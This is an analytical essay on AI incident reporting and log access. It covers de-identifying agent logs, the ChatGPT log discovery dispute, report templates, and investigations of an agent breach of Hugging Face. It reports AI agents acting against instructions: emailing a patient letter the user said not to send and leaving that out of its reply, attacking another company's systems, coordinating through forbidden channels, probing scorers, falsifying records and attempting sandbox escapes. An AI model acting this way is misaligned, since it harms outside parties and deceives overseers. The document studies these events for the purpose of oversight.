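Suppose a reviewer decides that the manager's own words are private and masks the second half of record 1, so that it reads "Draft a letter asking the insurer to cover OPERATION for PATIENT-1" followed by "USER TEXT REMOVED". The other six records stay the same. An investigator would see an agent that wrote a letter, found the drafting tool broken, emailed the letter to the correct insurer and reported that it was ready. The agent would seem to have handled the failure well, and the investigator would naturally recommend repairing the drafting tool.

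Nothing in the shortened log contradicts that conclusion, so a more careful investigator wouldn't necessarily do better. A short, neutral note such as "the removed text limited what the agent was allowed to do" would help, but the investigator would then have to trust the company's description of the most important evidence.

The instruction contains no name, number or place, so an automatic tool would probably leave it in. A blanket rule to remove everything the user typed is a greater danger, because it would delete the instruction. Before sending the log, the supplier could ask one employee to explain the incident from the original and another from the de-identified copy. If their explanations differ, the masking has removed something needed to understand the incident.

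This works well because the private details did not cause the incident. If the agent had confused Ruth Ellery with another patient, Ruth Elleray, the similarity of their names would have been the cause. The supplier could then replace the names with an invented pair that differs in the same way, or keep the real names for an investigator with supervised access to the original log.

### People who never used the system

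Ruth Ellery has no account with the supplier. She never saw its privacy notice, and she may not know that an AI system read her medical file. Many privacy controls would not protect her, because they apply to the account holder, in this case the manager. These controls include turning off chat history, hashing the user's email address and searching the log for the user's name.

The GDPR protects personal information regardless of who typed it. The surgeon's notes relate to the patient, and the manager's consent to share a conversation wouldn't count as hers. De-identification therefore has to cover everyone in the log, including the surgeon and the insurance employee who might appear in an earlier email.

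Identities are harder to remove from an agent's logs than from a chatbot's. A person typing into a chatbot chooses what to reveal about others, but an agent with access to a patient file or an inbox can log hundreds of names that the user never typed or saw. The supplier should check tool results as carefully as prompts. Limiting what the agent can read also helps, because the log then contains details about fewer people.

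### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

The largest public test of de-identified logs so far comes from a copyright case in which The New York Times and other news publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles without permission. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations to find out how the system used their work. The court had already ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, and the two sides then argued over which ones the publishers could see.

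OpenAI (2025) wrote in its November objection that the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted its offer of 20 million. OpenAI then began to decompress and de-identify the conversations. In October 2025, the publishers asked for all 20 million, but OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only conversations related to their articles. Each side accused the other of misrepresenting what they had agreed.

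Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She wrote that, whether or not the parties had agreed to it, OpenAI had failed to explain why its own "exhaustive" de-identification and the court's protective order were inadequate protections. The protective order restricts how the parties can use the material. She also pointed to a similar case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records.

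OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to set the order aside. It made several arguments:

- The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations might be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI called this an admission that more than 99.99% were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's output, a description that Wang rejected.
- People use ChatGPT for intimate letters, immigration questions and money problems. Reading those conversations is an intrusion even if nobody knows who wrote them.
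- De-identification can't guarantee anonymity, as the AOL case showed.
- In an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, an appeals court had refused to allow the disclosure of irrelevant conversations.

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), he reasoned that conversations containing none of the publishers' articles could still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found them sufficiently protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. He distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their communications to OpenAI.

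That distinction is reasonable for users but much weaker for the people they write about. If a user pasted in a sister's medical letter, the sister submitted nothing to OpenAI. OpenAI's argument about intrusion would also apply even if de-identification were perfect, since many people would object to a stranger reading their private letters even with their names removed. But searching for relevant conversations instead would have let OpenAI decide, through its search terms, what counted as evidence against it.

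The dispute then shifted to whether OpenAI had redacted too much. On 15 January, Wang called OpenAI's over-redaction of the conversations "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work quickly and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. The publishers alleged that billions of redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and journalists, according to Particle.news' summary of their filings, *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. Even one billion redactions would average 50 per conversation.

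If the allegation is right, the redactions had the same effect as masking the manager's instruction. Removing a person's name might be sensible in a health record, but in a copyright case a journalist's byline helps to show whose article ChatGPT reproduced. The publishers also complained that OpenAI had hashed the conversation identifiers, which made the logs harder to search and analyse. Both problems would be easier to avoid if the parties agreed which details had to stay before de-identification began.

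In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she postponed deciding whether to penalise the company. The publishers asked again for penalties on 9 July. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, replaced millions of those requested, and redacted the sample until it was "unusable". An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people not involved in the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

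OpenAI says it has complied with the order on the 20 million conversations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not decided the fair-use question by early November 2026. OpenAI had filed its opposition to the penalties on 14 August. Moreno (2026) notes in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that the penalties could bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations in its own defence.

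## What the incident report should contain

The de-identified clinic log records what the agent did, but not whether the early disclosure harmed the patient, why the agent had permission to send email, or what the supplier has done since. A recipient also can't tell what the supplier removed from the log. An incident report has to cover all of this, and the supplier has to be able to start the report before knowing the cause.

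### Four proposals

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists nine components for mandatory reports, most of them about the event and its harm. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the list, also offers it as a guide for voluntary reports. The OECD's 29 criteria are meant for anyone reporting an incident. Sidhu and colleagues drew up a form for a series of linked reports on one incident. Ezell and colleagues concentrate on evidence of an incident's causes, and separate what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators.

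| | Dixon and Frase | OECD framework | Sidhu and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Start and end | Date of the event | Start, detection and end | Timestamps, kept with the full log |
| System | System card, model card, datasheet | Use, autonomy, interacting systems | Model name and version, tools, autonomy, safeguards | Exact version, settings, tools and their versions |
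| Event log | No | No | No | Redacted copy |
| Harm | Seven types and seven severity factors | Type, severity, groups affected | Types, number of people affected, economic damage | No |
| Causes | Technical and other factors | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Suspected factors | Evidence for testing causes |
| Corrective action | Yes | Among the 88 candidate criteria | No | No |

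The first three all include when the event happened, which system was involved, who suffered what harm, and what might have caused it. None of them has a place for the event log, so a recipient would have only the reporter's description of what the agent did. All four also lack a field for what the reporter removed.

Dixon and Frase are the clearest about what kind of event belongs in a report. Unlike the OECD, they separate near misses from hazards, and they would make reporting mandatory for near misses and voluntary for hazards. Their technical component is weaker because a model card is a developer's general description of a model, and it would have been the same before and after the release that let the clinic's agent send email.

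Perset and colleagues kept a criterion for the OECD framework if it appeared in at least three of four existing schemes, then added others they considered essential. Two of the four schemes, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor, rely heavily on press coverage, so this method favours information that a journalist could supply. That suits a form open to everyone, but the method was unlikely to produce many fields that only a developer could fill in.

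Sidhu and colleagues' form includes the date of detection, which the American state laws leave out. It also defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal. They point out that the European Commission's template doesn't define its end date, so it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For the clinic letter, those days could be weeks apart.

Ezell and colleagues' division mostly works for the clinic letter, because the redacted log would include the drafting error. But they would reserve the change log, which records the new email permission, for investigators. The report itself should include any recent change that affected what the agent could do.

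### A report in seven parts

The four proposals can be combined in a layered report, in which a reader who needs only a warning can stop after the first part:

1. A short notice: whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, which product was involved, when the event happened, when the company detected it, and whether it could still be happening.
2. A timeline, with a de-identified extract from the event log.
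3. The deployment context, including recent changes to tools, permissions and safeguards.
4. The harm and the people affected.
5. Suspected causes, each with a level of confidence.
6. Corrective action, with evidence that it works.
7. A redaction statement: what the company removed, by what method, and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

Part 4 has to cover people who never used the system. Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission's template focuses narrowly on users, which would leave out Ruth Ellery. Their own form counts users and non-users separately.

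For dates and numbers, Sidhu and colleagues have the reporter mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Causes need a finer scale, such as established, likely, possible and ruled out, with the evidence for each rating. Companies should include the causes they ruled out, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether anyone considered them. Separating deliberate causes from accidental ones early also helps, because other companies may need a warning the same day if an attacker was involved. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* makes this separation with six mechanisms of harm, including misuse and cyberattacks as intentional and AI failures as unintentional.

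The redaction statement is the newest part of the report and probably the hardest to write honestly. A gap in a log can mean that the company masked a passage, deleted it on schedule, never recorded it, or never had it because another company held it. An investigator would respond differently to each, so the company should specify which applies. For masked passages, it should also give the reason (privacy, security or trade secrets) and identify who still holds the original.

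The company then has to assess whether the gaps make no difference to a reader, prevent a reader from checking a particular conclusion, or could lead a reader to a different conclusion. If the supplier had masked the manager's instruction not to send, only the third entry would be truthful. Because companies are assessing their own redactions, they should describe how they tested the assessment, for example by comparing explanations based on the original log with explanations based on the extract.

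### What a company can know, and when

In the first few days, the supplier might know that an agent emailed a letter against instructions and which version was running. It probably wouldn't know why, or how many other patients were affected.

| Stage | What the company can usually provide | What it may not know yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First days | Product and version, what the agent did, date of detection, steps to contain the problem | The cause and the number of people affected |
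| Updates | Log extract, recent changes, other sessions with the same pattern, better figures for harm | Whether the suspected causes made a difference |
| Final report | Test results, causes ruled out, evidence that the repair works | Sometimes the cause itself |

The Commission's template fits this sequence. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the first report has two open-ended questions, one about what went wrong and one about the likely cause, and the definitive answer can wait for the final report. The CSET and OECD schemes have detailed categories of cause from the start. The Commission's approach seems better for a first notice, because a company that has ticked "human error" on the second day may be slow to look for other causes.

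Under Sidhu and colleagues' proposal, the authority gives each incident a number when it receives the first report, and the company includes that number in every later report. Updates should also leave earlier answers visible. If a company changes the date it detected an incident from 12 March to 3 March, the authority needs to see the change, because the earlier date could mean that the company missed its reporting deadline.

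A final root-cause analysis needs the complete log, the exact configuration, the change history and the results of repeated runs. It also needs records of decisions, such as who approved the email permission and what they tested. Investigators can organise this material in a fault tree, which starts with the unwanted event and works back through the conditions that produced it. Sidhu and colleagues cite Mylius (2024), who used language models to suggest possible causes for such trees from incident reports.

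The top of the clinic's tree would be:

letter sent unchecked = agent attempts the email AND agent has permission AND filter allows it AND nobody has to approve it

The conditions are joined by AND, so removing any one of them would have stopped the letter from being sent. The possible explanations for the first condition are joined by OR, so if one were fixed, the others could still cause it. The model may have lost track of the instruction, it may have given delivery a higher priority, or the patient's file may have contained an instruction to send the letter.

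### The clinic letter, completed

Suppose the supplier reports the clinic letter voluntarily. The insurer replied 12 days after the email, and the clinic complained to the supplier the same day. In the final version below, day 0 is the day of the email, and the supplier gives the authority the calendar dates separately. The test results are invented.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Notice | Final report. Incident, not a near miss. An AI agent emailed an insurer a patient's letter that the user had asked to check first. Happened on day 0 (known). Detected on day 12 through a complaint (known). Could recur at clinics without an approval step. |
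| 2. Timeline and log | User asks for a draft and forbids sending (0 seconds). Drafting tool fails (47). Filter allows an email (51). Agent sends it (52). Reply to user doesn't mention sending (55). Seven-record extract attached. |
| 3. Deployment context | Live use at a clinic. Model, scaffolding and settings as listed in the attached configuration. A release on day −2 deliberately gave agents at all clinics permission to send email. Filter checked recipients only. No human approval. |
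| 4. Harm and people affected | One patient, not a user. Her health details reached her insurer before the clinic had checked them (known). Effect on her insurance claim unknown. A search for the same sequence of tool calls found one more patient (estimated total: two). |
| 5. Suspected causes | See the next table. |
| 6. Corrective action | Email permission switched off at this clinic on day 12. Approval step offered to all other clinics on day 30. In 400 test runs with the step on, the agent attempted 11 emails and the step held all 11. |
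| 7. Redaction statement | Names, dates, numbers, addresses and the operation replaced with consistent labels; clock times replaced with seconds. Letter and surgeon's notes withheld for privacy; supplier holds the originals. Readers can't check the finding that the notes contained no hidden instruction. No other effect on the conclusions found when two employees compared the original with the extract. |

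| Suspected cause | Confidence | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User asked the agent to send the letter | Ruled out | Record 1 |
| Hidden instruction in the patient's file | Ruled out | Two employees read the notes |
| Agent could send email without approval | Established | Configuration and record 6 |
| Instruction lost its effect after the drafting error | Likely | Agent sent the letter in 12 of 400 re-runs, but in 1 of 400 with the instruction repeated beside the error |
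| Agent sent the letter for the reason in its trace | Possible | Record 4; not tested |

### Can a reader tell the causes apart?

The report should let someone unfamiliar with the incident work out whether the manager told the agent to send the letter, the agent had a permission that the supplier never meant to give it, or the model acted against a clear instruction.

Record 1 rules out the first explanation. Assessing the second requires knowing both which permissions the supplier intended and which were in force. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly distinguish the tools available to an agent from the tools it used, and compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. The completed report shows that the supplier gave the email permission deliberately, although a drafting task didn't need it.

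That leaves the third explanation, which the log and the re-runs support. A reader would therefore conclude that the model made an error and that a broad permission allowed the error to have consequences. They can't read the surgeon's notes, so they would have to trust the supplier that the notes contained no hidden command. An investigator can at least see from the redaction statement which document to request.

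Shorter reports make it harder to tell which of the three explanations is right. "On 3 March, an AI agent emailed a patient's letter to an insurer" might satisfy a form that requires only a date and a plain description, but it fits all three. On Sidhu and colleagues' form, the supplier could describe the request accurately and correctly tick both "model issue" and "deployment context", but the reader would have no log to check the answers against. Ezell and colleagues' version would include the log and the list of tools. These would show that the model had acted against the instruction, but not that the email permission was new or whether the supplier had intended it.

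The completed report doesn't divide blame between the model's developer and the supplier, and the supplier would be a poor judge of that. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the people involved in an incident may give different accounts of it, so the clinic should be able to attach its own statement, especially if it disputes that it accepted the email permission.

### What the detail costs

Fixed fields are easier to compare than free text and usually safer to publish. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each contains many reports. But combinations of fixed fields can also identify a company. Sidhu and colleagues' form has eight boxes for types of harm and nine for suspected causes, and the reporter can tick any number of them. That allows about 131,000 combinations, so in a collection of a few thousand reports,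 many combinations could appear only once.

By contrast, a common combination of labels, such as "privacy violation", "model issue" and "deployment context", would fit the clinic letter and many unrelated incidents. An investigator needs a narrative to learn that the agent ignored an instruction after a tool failed.

Free text also makes it easier to leave things out, as Cruise did when its crash report omitted the dragging. If the form had included a question about whether the car moved after the impact, Cruise would have had to disclose the dragging or give a false answer. Fixed questions are therefore best for facts that a company might prefer to omit, and free text is best for the sequence of events. An authority could publish the fixed answers in broad categories and keep the narrative and log confidential.

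Long forms slow down the first notice. Dixon and Frase's full list includes an ethical impact assessment, which few companies could complete properly within 72 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that it may be hard at first to judge even how many users were harmed or whether the harm can be undone. Only part 1 should be compulsory at the start, and reporters should be able to answer "unknown" to most of its questions. For reports from the public, Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form covering the incident, the system and the circumstances.

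A form can also discourage reports by requiring too much information about the person filing it. Sidhu and colleagues make the reporter's name mandatory, which is reasonable for a company's official report but could deter an employee who wants to report their own employer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats reporter anonymity as a separate design choice, and a voluntary channel should probably allow anonymous reports.

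Technical detail can help attackers as well as investigators. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident at a company solely so that the law will force it to disclose confidential information. They also warn that publishing only totals may not protect confidentiality if someone can file false reports. Suppose an authority publishes a category only when it contains at least ten reports. A competitor could file nine false reports in a rare category. If the category then appeared in the published figures, the competitor would know that someone else had reported an incident of that kind. Authorities should verify who filed a report before they count it.

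The log extract could be dangerous. After an attack like EchoLeak, it would contain the hidden commands that made the attack work, and other attackers could copy them. Pustozerova and colleagues add that attackers could exploit AI agents that companies or authorities use to write or analyse reports. An authority that used a model to sort incoming reports might therefore expose that model to the same commands.

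The notice can name the affected product and the general type of flaw without including the commands. The company can replace the commands in the extract with a label, send the original to the authority in a separate restricted file, and list the removal in the redaction statement as a security measure. Once the flaw is fixed, the company should give the commands to other developers, who would otherwise struggle to test whether their own products have the same flaw.

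## How regulators and investigators get access to fuller logs

The redaction statement in the clinic report identifies who holds the surgeon's notes but gives nobody a right to read them. The table lists the five main ways outside bodies can learn more from a company's logs, ordered from least to most revealing.

| Route | Who sees user data | Who can check completeness | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
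| Aggregate figures | Only the company | Almost nobody | Companies count different things |
| De-identified extract | The recipient, with identities masked | Nobody without the original log | The company picks unrepresentative records |
| Queries run by the developer | Only the company | The authority, in part, by asking questions it can already answer | The company misreads the query or searches only some of its data |
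| Secure room or on-site reading | The investigators | The investigators, if they can compare separate sets of records | The company controls the time, the tools and what leaves the room |
| Compelled production | The authority, and sometimes a court and the opposing side | The authority, by comparing the records with other evidence | Delay, excessive collection and leaks |

### Figures, extracts and queries

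A regulator who receives only the total number of incidents can't tell whether any of them endangered anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report that Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* summarises. That total mixes events in real use with tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and companies can run their models hundreds of thousands of times. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its closed environment in 1.5% of runs, and Anthropic said the model couldn't have completed those tasks any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 escape attempts.

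A de-identified extract explains a single event much better, as the clinic log did, but the company chooses the event and the records.

With a query, the authority chooses the question and the developer runs it on the full logs. For example, an authority could ask the clinic's supplier how many sessions had a failed save_draft call followed within a minute by a send_email call, before and after the release that added the email permission. The supplier would answer with two numbers, without disclosing any letters.

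The authority can partly check such answers against what it already knows. If three clinics have complained to it about separate letters in March, a March total of two must be wrong. A total of three or more could still be incomplete.

Queries can also reveal more than anyone intended. If the supplier reports 40 unwanted letters across all clinics and 39 across all but one, the authority learns that the remaining clinic sent one. A few more questions about dates and types of letter could identify the patient. Somebody therefore has to review the queries together, because each may look harmless alone.

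### On-site reading and compelled production

Reading logs on site lets investigators follow a lead from one record to the next. They may see users' private material, but they don't need to take copies away. The company still decides when they can visit and which systems they can use.

One way to reduce that control is to have outsiders working inside the company before an incident happens, so that they already know its systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to "embedded evaluators", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic says theirs would have access comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic will pay and which already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other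 significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The objection is strong, since a critical finding could cost Accenture its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

Compelled production means a regulator, court or legislature orders a company to hand over records. It is the only route that works when a company refuses to cooperate. The dispute over ChatGPT logs showed how slow and contentious this process can be. Handing over records also creates a second copy of sensitive data that someone could steal.

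Outside investigators face that risk too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and systematically probed its public-facing systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An authority that stored complete logs from several developers would be a much more attractive target, so it should read the logs on each developer's premises when that is good enough.

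### Three reconstructions of the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach tested several of these routes at once. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. About 1,200 agents communicated with each other when they should have been isolated, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

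OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and Hugging Face published its own forensic analysis. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote the third reconstruction, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what they found at OpenAI's offices.

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research |
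| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Training and test runs, security records, stored files | Records of the attack on its own systems | Transcripts with reasoning, and messages between agents |
| Period | May to July | About two and a half days | 26 June to 13 July, almost all of it from 7 July |
| Access | Its own systems, with no fixed limit | Its own systems, with no fixed limit | Six days, over three visits |
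| Volume | Millions of runs | About 17,600 actions | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Main gap | No outside check of its own decisions | The agents' reasoning and the activity inside OpenAI | The main model, its training and OpenAI's response |

The Hugging Face count comes from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

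Hugging Face could see what the intruder was doing, and it cut off access on 13 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Connecting the attack to OpenAI required records from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

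The reconstructions differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Each explanation could be true of some agents, but the fix depends on which one applies. Hiding the solutions might be enough to stop an agent that is trying to steal them, but an agent that is trying to fool the scorer could keep looking for other ways.

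There is more agreement about the role of impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues cite the test's designers, who think 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. On either figure, the faulty tasks probably contributed to the breach. A company could look for the same fault in other tests without reading any user's conversation.

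### Checking that the logs were complete

The METR and Redwood investigation began as a two-day visit in late July. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way is useful for describing the attack but not for estimating how many agents took part, because it over-represents those that did.

OpenAI invited the researchers back twice in August. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that used the main communication channel. The researchers then randomly sampled 100 messages from that channel and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity.

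This check worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records. Someone investigating the clinic letter could run the same check by taking 100 emails from the mail provider's records and looking for the matching tool calls in the supplier's log.

OpenAI still supplied both sets of records. The researchers could ask for more data but couldn't search its infrastructure themselves. They worked directly with 1.2 million of the about 20 million entries in the channel's storage area. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest, which did not look like deliberate communication. Even an on-site investigation may therefore depend on queries that the developer runs.

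Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of some records, although OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

### Using AI models to read the logs

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. If each had five million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week would need about seven weeks to finish one and more than 170 years to finish all 1,300. By the last visit, the researchers could send 400 million tokens a minute to OpenAI's models, which would be enough to process all 1,300 in under 20 minutes.

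The researchers used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made several mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

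GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Copies of it made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and an unreleased research model made up almost all the rest. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

A second model from another developer could be a useful check, though OpenAI might reasonably refuse to show confidential transcripts to a competitor's system. An open-weight model running inside OpenAI's offices would avoid that problem. Either way, people should read a random sample of transcripts in full, since an analysis agent is unlikely to flag the passages it has misunderstood.

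### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the researchers, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed anything, and whether the test itself contributed. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how far the compromise extended, or how well OpenAI responded.

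OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

The report opens with a statement from the researchers that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The researchers had read the original material, so their statement is more credible than one from the company would be. But it covers only what they saw and concluded, and the terms had already limited both.

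Critics thought the terms gave OpenAI too much control. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, had already warned in July that AI developers largely decide what outside researchers and officials get to see. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". House members had asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late.

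Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and asked for documents by 1 October. He objected that OpenAI had redacted many important details and that the researchers couldn't query the main model, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). A congressional letter reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to any information. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September.

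Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised their usage limits when they asked. It also invited them back to fix gaps they identified. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. METR took no payment, although OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

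They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings. This is a good reason not to rely on invitations alone, because an investigator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient. A regulator with a legal right of access wouldn't have the same problem.

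The most serious omission was what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the unsanctioned channel and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test run, and the on-call team advised that it didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service.
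- On 7 July, the cyber tests resumed.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' communication in early July, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Because this account embarrasses OpenAI, it is probably accurate, though it may be incomplete. The METR and Redwood researchers had no mandate to check it against messages, tickets and approvals. Those records would also help show whether Hawley was right to call OpenAI "reckless" for continuing the tests.

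Altman has said that OpenAI has been slower than it would have liked because it is trying to balance transparency against the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs". That is a fair reason for delay in explaining the agents' conduct, but a much weaker one for delay in explaining a decision that a few people made on 27 June.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR set out its own requirements on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, independent researchers need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation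 to take weeks or months.

The table compares the list with what the researchers received and what governments can demand.

| Requirement | METR and Redwood in 2026 | European Commission | American authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Can request access to a general-purpose model; uncertain for one that was never released | No general power |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Most of the relevant transcripts, many with gaps | Can request information it needs to assess compliance | Can subpoena existing records in some investigations |
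| Interview staff | Nine researchers, voluntarily | No express power in the articles on these models | Can compel testimony in some investigations |
| Search the training data | No | Possibly, as part of an evaluation | No general power |
| Ablation tests | No | No express power | No general power |

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a model's provider. If the answers aren't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

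These powers are considerable, but the unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. Investigators can't find out why that model behaved as it did by running only GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, and a supervised re-run should still be possible because OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage.

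In the United States, several bodies can obtain part of the evidence. State attorneys general can subpoena documents, congressional committees can compel testimony, and courts can order the parties to a lawsuit to share records. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the breach. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case proceeds, the group may obtain logs that neither METR nor Congress has seen, but only those relevant to its claims.

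None of these bodies has all the powers and skills on METR's list. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, note that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. OpenAI now supports mandatory national rules that include independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It will be harder to agree on who chooses the assessors and what they may see.

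Such a body would first need to hear about incidents. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to hack another company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, an investigator with every power in the table might not have known there was an incident to investigate.

### How aviation learns from near misses

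American aviation uses an intermediary to collect reports of this kind. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

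The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976, the reports have therefore gone to NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works in roughly this order:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened and gives their name and contact details.
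2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person to clarify it.
3. NASA returns the part of the form with the person's name and keeps no copy. The returned slip proves that they filed a report.
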